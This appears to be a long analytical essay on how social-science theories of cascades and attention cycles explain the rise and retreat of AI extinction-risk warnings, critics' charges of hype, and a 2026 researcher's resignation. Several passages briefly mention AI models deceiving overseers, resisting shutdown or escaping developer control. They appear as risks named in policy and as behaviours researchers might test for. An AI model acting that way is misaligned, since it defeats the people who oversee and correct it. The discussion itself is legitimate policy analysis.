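To identify falsification, a researcher would have to compare what people say when others can identify them with what the same or similar people say anonymously. Investigators could invite a few thousand AI researchers to estimate the risk of extinction and tell a random half that their answers will appear beside their names. Lower estimates from the named half would indicate hidden worry, and higher ones hidden doubt. The investigators would also have to count those who refused to be named, since they might have the most to hide.

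A list experiment hides each respondent's answer to a sensitive question, even from the investigator. Half of the sample, chosen at random, receives four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, such as "I think AI has at least a 10 percent chance of killing everyone." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive one. If only 25 percent of a similar group said so under their own names, about 15 percent would be hiding their worry.

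The method needs many people, which makes it hard to use within a single company. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 28 points, too wide to detect anything but very widespread concealment.

It would be cheaper to ask researchers to guess what their colleagues think. If the median researcher put the risk at 10 percent but thought most colleagues would say 1 percent, people in the field must be expressing less worry than they feel. If researchers instead overestimated their colleagues' worry, that would suggest they have doubts about the risk that they don't voice. Neither result would prove that people were afraid to speak, since colleagues may just talk about other things.

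No study appears to have used any of these methods to measure AI researchers' hidden views on extinction. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has designed an anonymous survey of employees at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI says it will not rank the companies, so employees gain nothing by making their own company look good. The survey could reach many of the people whom Grace's survey probably missed. But to measure concealment, it would also have to ask what employees are willing to say under their own names.

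## The retreat from extinction risk in policy after 2023

Hardly any official text mentioned extinction even in 2023, before the retreat began. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) did not use the word, but it warned of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced systems. Between September 2024 and February 2026, several governments and one leading AI company dropped or softened commitments they had made after the warnings, or refused to make new ones. Few of them said the risk had turned out to be small.

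### What governments and Anthropic withdrew

California's Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, would have put some of the demands made in the warnings into law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state assembly passed the bill by a wide margin.

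Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with the bill's main sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He objected to regulating models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". This is a sensible demand for most hazards, but such evidence can hardly ever be gathered in advance for a danger without precedent. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported.

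The federal retreat was more abrupt. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His order listed a model's ability to evade human control through deception as a serious risk. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 mostly unrelated measures, and the introduction criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" without mentioning AI. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, but Trump gave no reason to think the risk was smaller than Biden had believed.

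Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told officials to identify and undo actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy. Even so, the July 2025 action plan recommended testing AI systems for national security risks and researching how to control them.

The summit after Seoul was the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called AI a "major paradigm shift" for societies. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists innovation, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration among the statement's priorities. The statement included safety in a list of qualities, calling for AI that was "open, inclusive,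 transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but it omitted Bletchley's warning about control. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. His speech cannot explain the omission, because the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that diplomats already had the text on 7 February.

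The list of countries that signed the 2025 statement on open, ethical AI is a poor guide to which governments were still worried about AI's dangers. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) notes that Britain also refused to sign. The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security, so it objected partly because the statement did too little to address danger. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* nevertheless took the refusal as a hint that Britain would pursue growth without regulation.

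That same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It did not mention loss of control, although the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that future risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that Britain must not ignore them. Computing's claim that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" was therefore wrong, although the institute did drop bias and freedom of speech.

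Anthropic retreated a year later. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers of its next models, but in February 2026 it removed that promise from its safety policy. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was arguably the most important change, because the promise had applied to the company's own conduct and did not depend on any government.

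### What did not recede

Campaigners became bolder while governments softened their language. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The following month the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The preamble listed extinction among the dangers. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had in 2023, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

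Support for regulation also survived. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Few of the 99 were voting out of concern about extinction. Opponents of the moratorium talked mainly about children, artists and states' right to make their own laws, so the vote is good evidence that senators distrusted the industry but not that they feared for humanity.

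Newsom signed a weaker law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Britain's AI Security Institute is also still operating, and describes its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI".

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

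A long-standing theory in political science predicts that interest in almost any public problem will fade. The economist Anthony Downs developed it while asking how long Americans would go on caring about the environment. Downs (1972) argued that public interest reflects changes in real conditions less than it reflects a regular cycle with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad situation exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
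2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed and is confident that the problem can soon be solved.
3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because the problem arises from something that benefits millions.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, some suppress the thought and others get bored, while a newer issue attracts attention.
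5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually survive.

The stages of Downs's cycle seem to fit AI, but extinction risk only partly matches the kind of problem he thought goes through them. Experts worried for years, ChatGPT and the open letters alarmed the public, leaders met at Bletchley, and then the expense of precautions became clear. Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, usually those that harm a minority much more than the majority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting. Extinction by AI meets the second condition, since AI companies and their users benefit from the technology. It does not meet the first, because everyone would die. On the third, extinction is a gripping subject, but the media would have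 no events to film before it happened.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it with 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity in nearly every policy area had a clear peak. After the peak, governments more often replaced organisations than abolished them without a successor. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is probably too high, because the paper's "1970s" ran until mid-1982. The yearly rate of activity, which allows for the longer period, fell in transport but roughly doubled in welfare and education.

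AI policy since 2023 has partly followed this pattern. Britain renamed its institute instead of closing it, the United States did the same in June 2025, and California replaced a failed bill with a weaker law. Biden's order is the exception, because Trump abolished its reporting requirement without replacing it.

### Four explanations of the retreat

The cycle is one of four plausible explanations for the retreat. A fragile cascade may also have collapsed, new governments and commercial interests may have brought the retreat about, or policymakers may have been responding to evidence. Each of the four would leave different signs.

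| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Fragile cascade | Officials who had endorsed the warning drop it after a small shock, such as one prominent defection, although their interests and the evidence about AI are unchanged |
| Issue-attention cycle | The public loses interest before policy changes, even in countries where the same party stays in power |
| New governments and interests | Policy shifts when office-holders or competitive pressures change, while estimates of the risk stay the same |
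| New evidence | The people who see the most test results lower their estimates first, and officials cite those results |

The cascade explanation has some appeal because most officials had accepted the warning on other people's authority. Kuran and Sunstein expect a judgement based on so little information to shift after a small shock. But nobody has identified the shock, and no prominent scientist who signed the 2023 statement led others to abandon it by recanting. Many of the officials, including Sunak and Biden, left office rather than changing their minds. Ursula von der Leyen is a better test because she remained president of the European Commission throughout. In 2023 she repeated the extinction warning, and in Paris she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for investment in AI. She might have followed prevailing opinion both times, but she also had a new reason to emphasise investment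 because European leaders had become worried about falling behind the United States and China.

Public boredom is hard to reconcile with the veto of California's AI safety bill. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, claimed in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the public was on its side. The group had an obvious motive for saying so, but even the bill's opponents did not argue that Californians had lost interest in AI. The bill's costs were also concentrated on a few companies, whereas in the third stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle many people realize that they would have to make sacrifices themselves. Attention also differs from belief. Gupta (2015) gives the example of a person who believes global warming is harmful but rarely thinks about it. To show that boredom drove policy, we would need counts of media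 coverage and repeated polls showing that interest fell before policy changed.

**New governments and interests** explain more of the record. American federal policy reversed on the day the presidency changed hands. In California the governor stayed the same, but business groups had lobbied against SB 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Chamber of Commerce among those that urged a veto, and CalChamber later thanked Newsom in a statement that said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". This doesn't prove the lobbying persuaded him, though his own veto message made a similar point about innovation. Anthropic's new condition for a pause refers directly to its competitors, and a rival's progress gives a company more to lose by pausing without making the technology any safer.

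In Britain, economic interests are a more likely cause of the retreat than the election. The Labour Party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, so the change of party should have strengthened British policy. But by the time the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, the government had not introduced a bill to create those rules and was presenting AI mainly as a source of growth.

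New evidence is the weakest explanation for the retreat. Newsom asked for better evidence but did not claim to have evidence that the danger was small. Kyle's letter described "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. In Katja Grace's anonymous surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was higher in December 2024 than in October 2023.

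The lack of any disaster may still have reassured politicians. That would be reasonable if the warnings had predicted catastrophe from GPT-4 itself, but the main ones were about more advanced systems and gave no date. Suppose that in mid-2023 a person saw a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years. After two safe years, she should still put that chance at about 4.9 percent.

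The causes probably differed from place to place, but in each case support weakened when it began to cost money. Signing a one-sentence statement in 2023 committed nobody to anything, while a liability law or a promise to pause could be very expensive. We would expect this pattern if interests were the main cause.

### How a serious risk can lose attention

Of these explanations, only new evidence gives us a reason to think that the danger was small. A cascade can collapse even when the belief it spread was true. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a single contrary report can stop people from joining a consensus, but if signals are right 70 percent of the time, the consensus is still correct in about 57 percent of such cases.

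Kuran and Sunstein, best known for explaining excessive alarm, expect neglect to arise in the same way. They write in a footnote that as contrary views disappear from discussion, the process can dampen concern about dangers that "happen to be very serious". Governments then do too little, which can cause many premature deaths. They also imagine a world in which global warming is a grave problem but people treat anyone who stresses it as a fanatic. Those who privately agree keep quiet, so it takes longer for enough people to become willing to act. Campaigners can do a valuable service by breaking that silence.

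Something similar might have happened among officials after 2023. If "safety" had begun to sound naive or hostile to growth, an official who still feared a loss of control would have had a reason to talk about security instead. Kyle's letter to a specialist committee fits this idea, because it raised the danger from the models themselves, which his press release left out. This is only weak evidence, since he also had the letter placed in the parliamentary libraries, where anyone could find it, and a press release about crime has little room for speculative risks. Interviews with officials who served under both names would be better evidence, especially if they described worries they had stopped putting in writing.

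## Campaigns that call AI risk hype or panic

Criticism began within hours of the Center for AI Safety's statement, and officials who played down the risk of extinction after 2023 could use that criticism. Some critics say that extinction by AI is implausible. Others say that talk of extinction serves AI companies or distracts people from the harm AI already does. Still others call the fear a technopanic, a critics' term for public fear out of proportion to the harm a new technology does, and expect it to produce bad laws.

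The critics often disagree with each other. Lazar and colleagues want governments to do more about inequality and the power of AI companies, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen considers worries about inequality and misinformation part of the panic.

### Whether extinction is plausible

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued in July 2023 that the usual ways one species wipes out another, by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, do not apply to AI. People supply AI's electricity, chips and networks, and a superintelligent system would presumably understand this and keep them alive. It could do without people only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, making chips and building power plants. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Richards and colleagues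 accept that extinction is possible, but deny that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

This is a good argument against sudden extinction by a system like those of 2023. It is weaker against later systems, because competition could push companies past each checkpoint, and people may not recognise the checkpoints. The argument also assumes that the system would protect its own future. It might not do so if it misjudged its dependence on people or had a goal that did not require it to last. The RAND team that studied extinction thought a combination of pathogens could kill almost everyone, and an attack of that kind would not require an automated economy.

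Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, so the calculation doesn't help set priorities. They note that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also wipe us out.

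The objection works against arguments that rely on an infinite loss, but the warnings about AI can be made without one. A 5 percent chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs strike roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a one in a million chance per century. A 5 percent risk from AI would be 50,000 times as large. The disagreement is about whether a figure like 5 percent, which is an opinion and not a measurement, belongs in such a calculation.

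Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he could not see how AI would lead to extinction, and said he would keep an open mind and talk to some people who might. It is reasonable to expect people who warn of an unprecedented danger to explain how it would happen. But Ng's failure to think of a way is only weak evidence that there is none, because his expertise is in AI and the answer also depends on pathogens, weapons and power grids.

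In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z, that called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "profound category error". He wrote that AI is code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system can pursue a goal without being alive or having desires, as a chess program does when it blocks its opponent's plans.

Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what would show the fear to be wrong. Researchers can't test extinction itself, but they can test for some of the steps towards it, such as a model deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown. If they looked hard for such behaviour in increasingly capable models and never found it, that would be evidence against the fear.

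### Whether the warnings serve companies or distract from present harms

Lazar and colleagues suspected company heads of seeking rules that would entrench their own power. Another suspicion is that frightening talk works as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied chatbot companies' websites, comments by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, and listed talk of an apocalypse among the building blocks of the hype about chatbots. However, Bareis defines hype as "exaggerated and implausible", so a critic who calls a warning hype has to show that the danger is implausible, and a company's motive to exaggerate is not enough to show that.

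Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. This distraction argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Richards and colleagues suggest that the shift could happen because governments pass only so many laws a year and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If they are right, a cascade of concern about extinction would be accompanied by an unavailability cascade about bias or surveillance.

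Measures against the two kinds of harm can also conflict. Limits on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but Richards and colleagues warn that such limits could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. Lazar and colleagues argue that a "rogue human" using AI is likely to cause any given harm long before a rogue AI could. They would begin with institutions that reduce existing risks, which would also better prepare society for later ones.

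### Experiments on the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

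Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

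| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The headlines made existential harm seem more feasible, and most of the changes in ratings of immediate harm were small increases. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi's figures imply a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 result, so a fall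 as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they don't show what years of coverage would do. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a legislator who spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

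Funding and policy in 2023 also give the distraction argument little support. In August, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times the yearly amount of its 2021 grant ($570,000 over five years). In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models.

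Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after the warnings, although searches about copyright tended to fall when interest in existential risk was high. The summit at Bletchley Park is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers. None of this shows how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything about AI, which could have hidden a modest distraction from those harms.

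Some campaigners against extreme risks have found that warnings about extinction do not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth, so they respond more to warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings about extinction are unlikely to be distracting the public from those subjects, though they might still distract officials.

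### Technopanic and bad law

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, accept that algorithms can do real harm and that many critics of AI argue calmly. They object to attempts to terrify the public, which they think will lead politicians to adopt rules that prevent useful inventions. Thierer and Barkley also have a cause to promote, since they work for policy groups that favour light regulation.

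They describe the coverage of early 2023 as a competition between headlines that culminated in a TIME cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY". Their signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and a failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. Their examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME and a magazine editor's call for an indefinite ban on AI.

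Their concern about bad rules deserves serious attention because the harm from such rules is easy to overlook. If a rule prevents a drug from being developed, nobody can identify the patients the drug would have saved. The estimated deaths from air pollution after Germany closed its nuclear reactors suggest that precaution can also kill people.

But most of the signs describe a style of writing, so a true warning in frightening language would show them too. Ignoring a policy's drawbacks is an exception, because it weakens the case for the policy even if the danger is real. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also define technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to a technology, which includes justified responses, although the word "technopanic" implies exaggeration.

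The fear of drastic legislation has so far proved largely unfounded. No government adopted the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky wanted, and several weakened the modest commitments they had made in 2023. The critics might answer that their campaign helped prevent drastic laws.

### Past panics as evidence

People who call the fear of AI a panic often point to earlier panics. Ng recommended a website that collects examples, such as claims that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives a more careful account. In 1941 a paediatrician reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Today many parents would be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of using their phones.

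Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. People become worried about a new technology, often because they think it determines how society changes.
2. Politicians use the worry for political gain and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from the beginning, because they have no general theory to carry over from earlier technologies.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and a newer technology restarts the cycle.

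Future, a magazine that Andreessen's firm published, introduced Orben's theory to its readers. But Orben's main complaint is that research is too slow to help society manage new technologies, which doesn't imply that the worries are groundless.

Most of her cases also involve children and entertainment. In such panics, the people raising the alarm usually think that others are at risk but they are not. Those who warn of extinction from AI think they would die too, and some of them built the technology. Ng acknowledged part of this difference when he wrote that the current fears had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

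Past false alarms can still be evidence about AI if the examples are representative of past warnings. Suppose that 100 new technologies each prompted a serious warning and ten of the warnings were right. Someone who collected only the false alarms could list 90 examples, and a reader who took the list as typical would conclude that such warnings are never right. The list would leave out warnings like those from doctors in the 1920s about lead in petrol and from chemists in 1974 that refrigerants and spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. If a warning were about extinction, a one in ten chance that it was right would be enough to worry about.

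Another problem with a list of failed extinction predictions is that anyone alive to read it would see only failures, however great the past dangers had been, because if a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list.

Well-founded fears can also fade. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) cites past "privacy panic cycles" over portable cameras and drones to suggest that some concerns about AI may subside as people get used to it. But people may have stopped worrying about cameras because they got used to having less privacy, and they could not get used to extinction.

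### Andreessen's reading of Kuran and Sunstein

In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls the theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. The undated post, on a newsletter he seems to have started in the first half of 2023, does not mention AI. But in his essay for a16z, he describes fear of new technology in similar terms, as a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world.

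Much of his summary is accurate. He quotes Kuran and Sunstein's point that availability entrepreneurs can come from anywhere, including "the business sector". He says startup founders are availability entrepreneurs too, and admits he is trying to start a cascade about cascades. He also warns readers not to judge a topic's importance by the size of the cascade around it.

Andreessen departs further from Kuran and Sunstein when he treats the topic of a cascade as "more or less arbitrary". They agree that cascades can form around minor risks, and say that a conspicuous event usually triggers them. But they also say that other forces can keep beliefs in line with the facts, and that people with good private information may remain unmoved. They add that campaigns to start cascades often do good by "overcoming public torpor" and opening debate on neglected problems. Andreessen credits cascades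 with spreading individualism and democracy, but he opens his post with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten people with mostly imaginary hobgoblins.

Andreessen's essay on AI contrasts more sharply with Kuran and Sunstein's view. He writes that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational", whereas they write that "There is nothing irrational about participating in an informational cascade". He also describes AI safety specialists as "paid to be doomers", while Kuran and Sunstein were more willing to accept that campaigners were sincere.

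Kuran and Sunstein also give examples of companies running such campaigns. Businesses publicised unusually large damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the oil and shipping companies that would have to pay for stricter safeguards reminded people of the boy who cried wolf. A campaign that calls AI risk hype could work the same way.

Andreessen judges his opponents using the economists' distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely supported the prohibition of alcohol, and "bootleggers", who profited from it. He says that anyone paid to encourage fear of AI is probably a bootlegger. By that test, we should also be suspicious of him, since AI was central to many of the startups he invests in (Fortune, 2023). In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the interviewer said he usually avoided venture capitalists as guests because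 they tend to promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that none of the other guests did that. The reply was fair, but if everyone has an interest, we have to judge the arguments on their merits, as his essay also recommends.

### Whether dismissal is a counter-cascade

A counter-cascade is a cascade in the opposite direction, here towards dismissing AI risk. The label "doomer" could help produce one by making people embarrassed to admit they are afraid. Andreessen calls concern about AI risk a cult and compares it to groups such as the Manson Family. Such insults would contribute to a reputational cascade if people who shared the concern stopped voicing it. The anonymous surveys of AI researchers fit this idea to some extent, because the researchers' estimates of the risk rose slightly while governments were talking about it less. But prominent researchers kept warning about extinction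 under their own names, so the label did not silence them. Junior officials and startup employees may be easier to embarrass, but there is no good evidence either way.

Political spending can put pressure on people who don't care what Andreessen calls them. In August 2025 his firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. The donors had obvious interests in opposing such laws, so their spending is not evidence that they were copying one another. A reputational cascade could follow if other legislators saw what happened to Bores and dropped similar bills. To detect one, we would need to find legislators who still supported regulation in private but had stopped saying so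 in public. There is also pressure from the other side, since Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

Officials can add to the pressure. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would favour it. Kuran and Sunstein would expect such a charge to carry more weight from a senior official than from a blogger, and a company that wanted government contracts might well stop calling for regulation in response. Anthropic, however, continued to call for it.

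According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but said that catastrophic risks, though less likely than other harms, could not be ruled out. This more careful position reads more like an attempt to weigh the evidence than to shame anyone.

Ng cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who had said that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the fears of the "loud" safety crowd. Manning said these people were quiet because they were busy building useful software, so their silence need not mean that anyone had intimidated them. The anonymous surveys cast some doubt on his claim of a majority. About half of those who answered in December 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, though most of the researchers invited did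 not reply.

The technically trained critics are the hardest to explain as part of a counter-cascade. Ng and Richards and colleagues know how AI systems work, and they gave their own reasons for doubting the danger rather than simply repeating a popular view. Some of those reasons come from evolutionary biology and economics, where they have less expertise. Richards and two of his three co-authors belong to Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and the four published their disagreement seven weeks after Bengio signed the extinction statement.

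## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the alarm of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had been almost unknown, but Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day.

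Researchers more senior than Coxon had left AI companies with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. If their argument was the same as his, something else must explain why his warning drew more attention.

### Three resignations and their view counts

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier resignation posts. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and resigned in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. The article appeared in Fortune with a note disclosing that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor had verified the information, but the figures are still worth checking.

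Other reports support the figure for Coxon. PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million the same day, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million the following afternoon. The figure for Sharma is less certain. The American Bazaar also reported over a million, but The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reported more than 7 million, perhaps because it counted later.

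| Researcher | Position | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of Anthropic's safeguards research team | About 1 million at first, possibly over 7 million later |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, four months at Anthropic | Over 150 million in two days, about 170 million by late September |

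If the higher figure is right, Sharma got slightly more views than Leike, and Coxon got about 24 times as many as Sharma rather than over 100 times as many, which is still a very large gap.

View counts are a poor measure of belief. X records a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, and can count the same person more than once. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, an Austrian newspaper article, said that 171 million people had read the message. People who share a post to ridicule it also add to its views. And many readers did not need persuading. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent of whom already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy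 humanity.

The warnings also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests in calling Leike's post "nearly identical". Leike complained that OpenAI was putting products before safety. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of connected crises. Coxon named one outcome, gave it a date and claimed to reveal what insiders feared in private. Kasperson and colleagues would expect such a message to alarm people more, so the wording may explain some of the difference in alarm.

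### The colleagues who backed him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10 percent within the next decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also quotes his caveat that current models were not an extinction threat. Coxon made the same point on CNN. Hubinger's support was a little weaker than it sounded, because his "next decade" ran until 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" meant about 2030.

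Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, endorsed Coxon's account. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* lists support from outside the company. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that an irreversible loss of control could come very soon and that most people could die. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the industry needed to slow down.

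Coxon probably didn't cause these people's fears. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while The Next Web gives roughly 1,400, presumably because more people signed later. The letter shows that many insiders were worried enough to make a public demand two months before Coxon resigned, although wanting the means to slow down doesn't imply that they expected extinction.

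### Politicians and company heads

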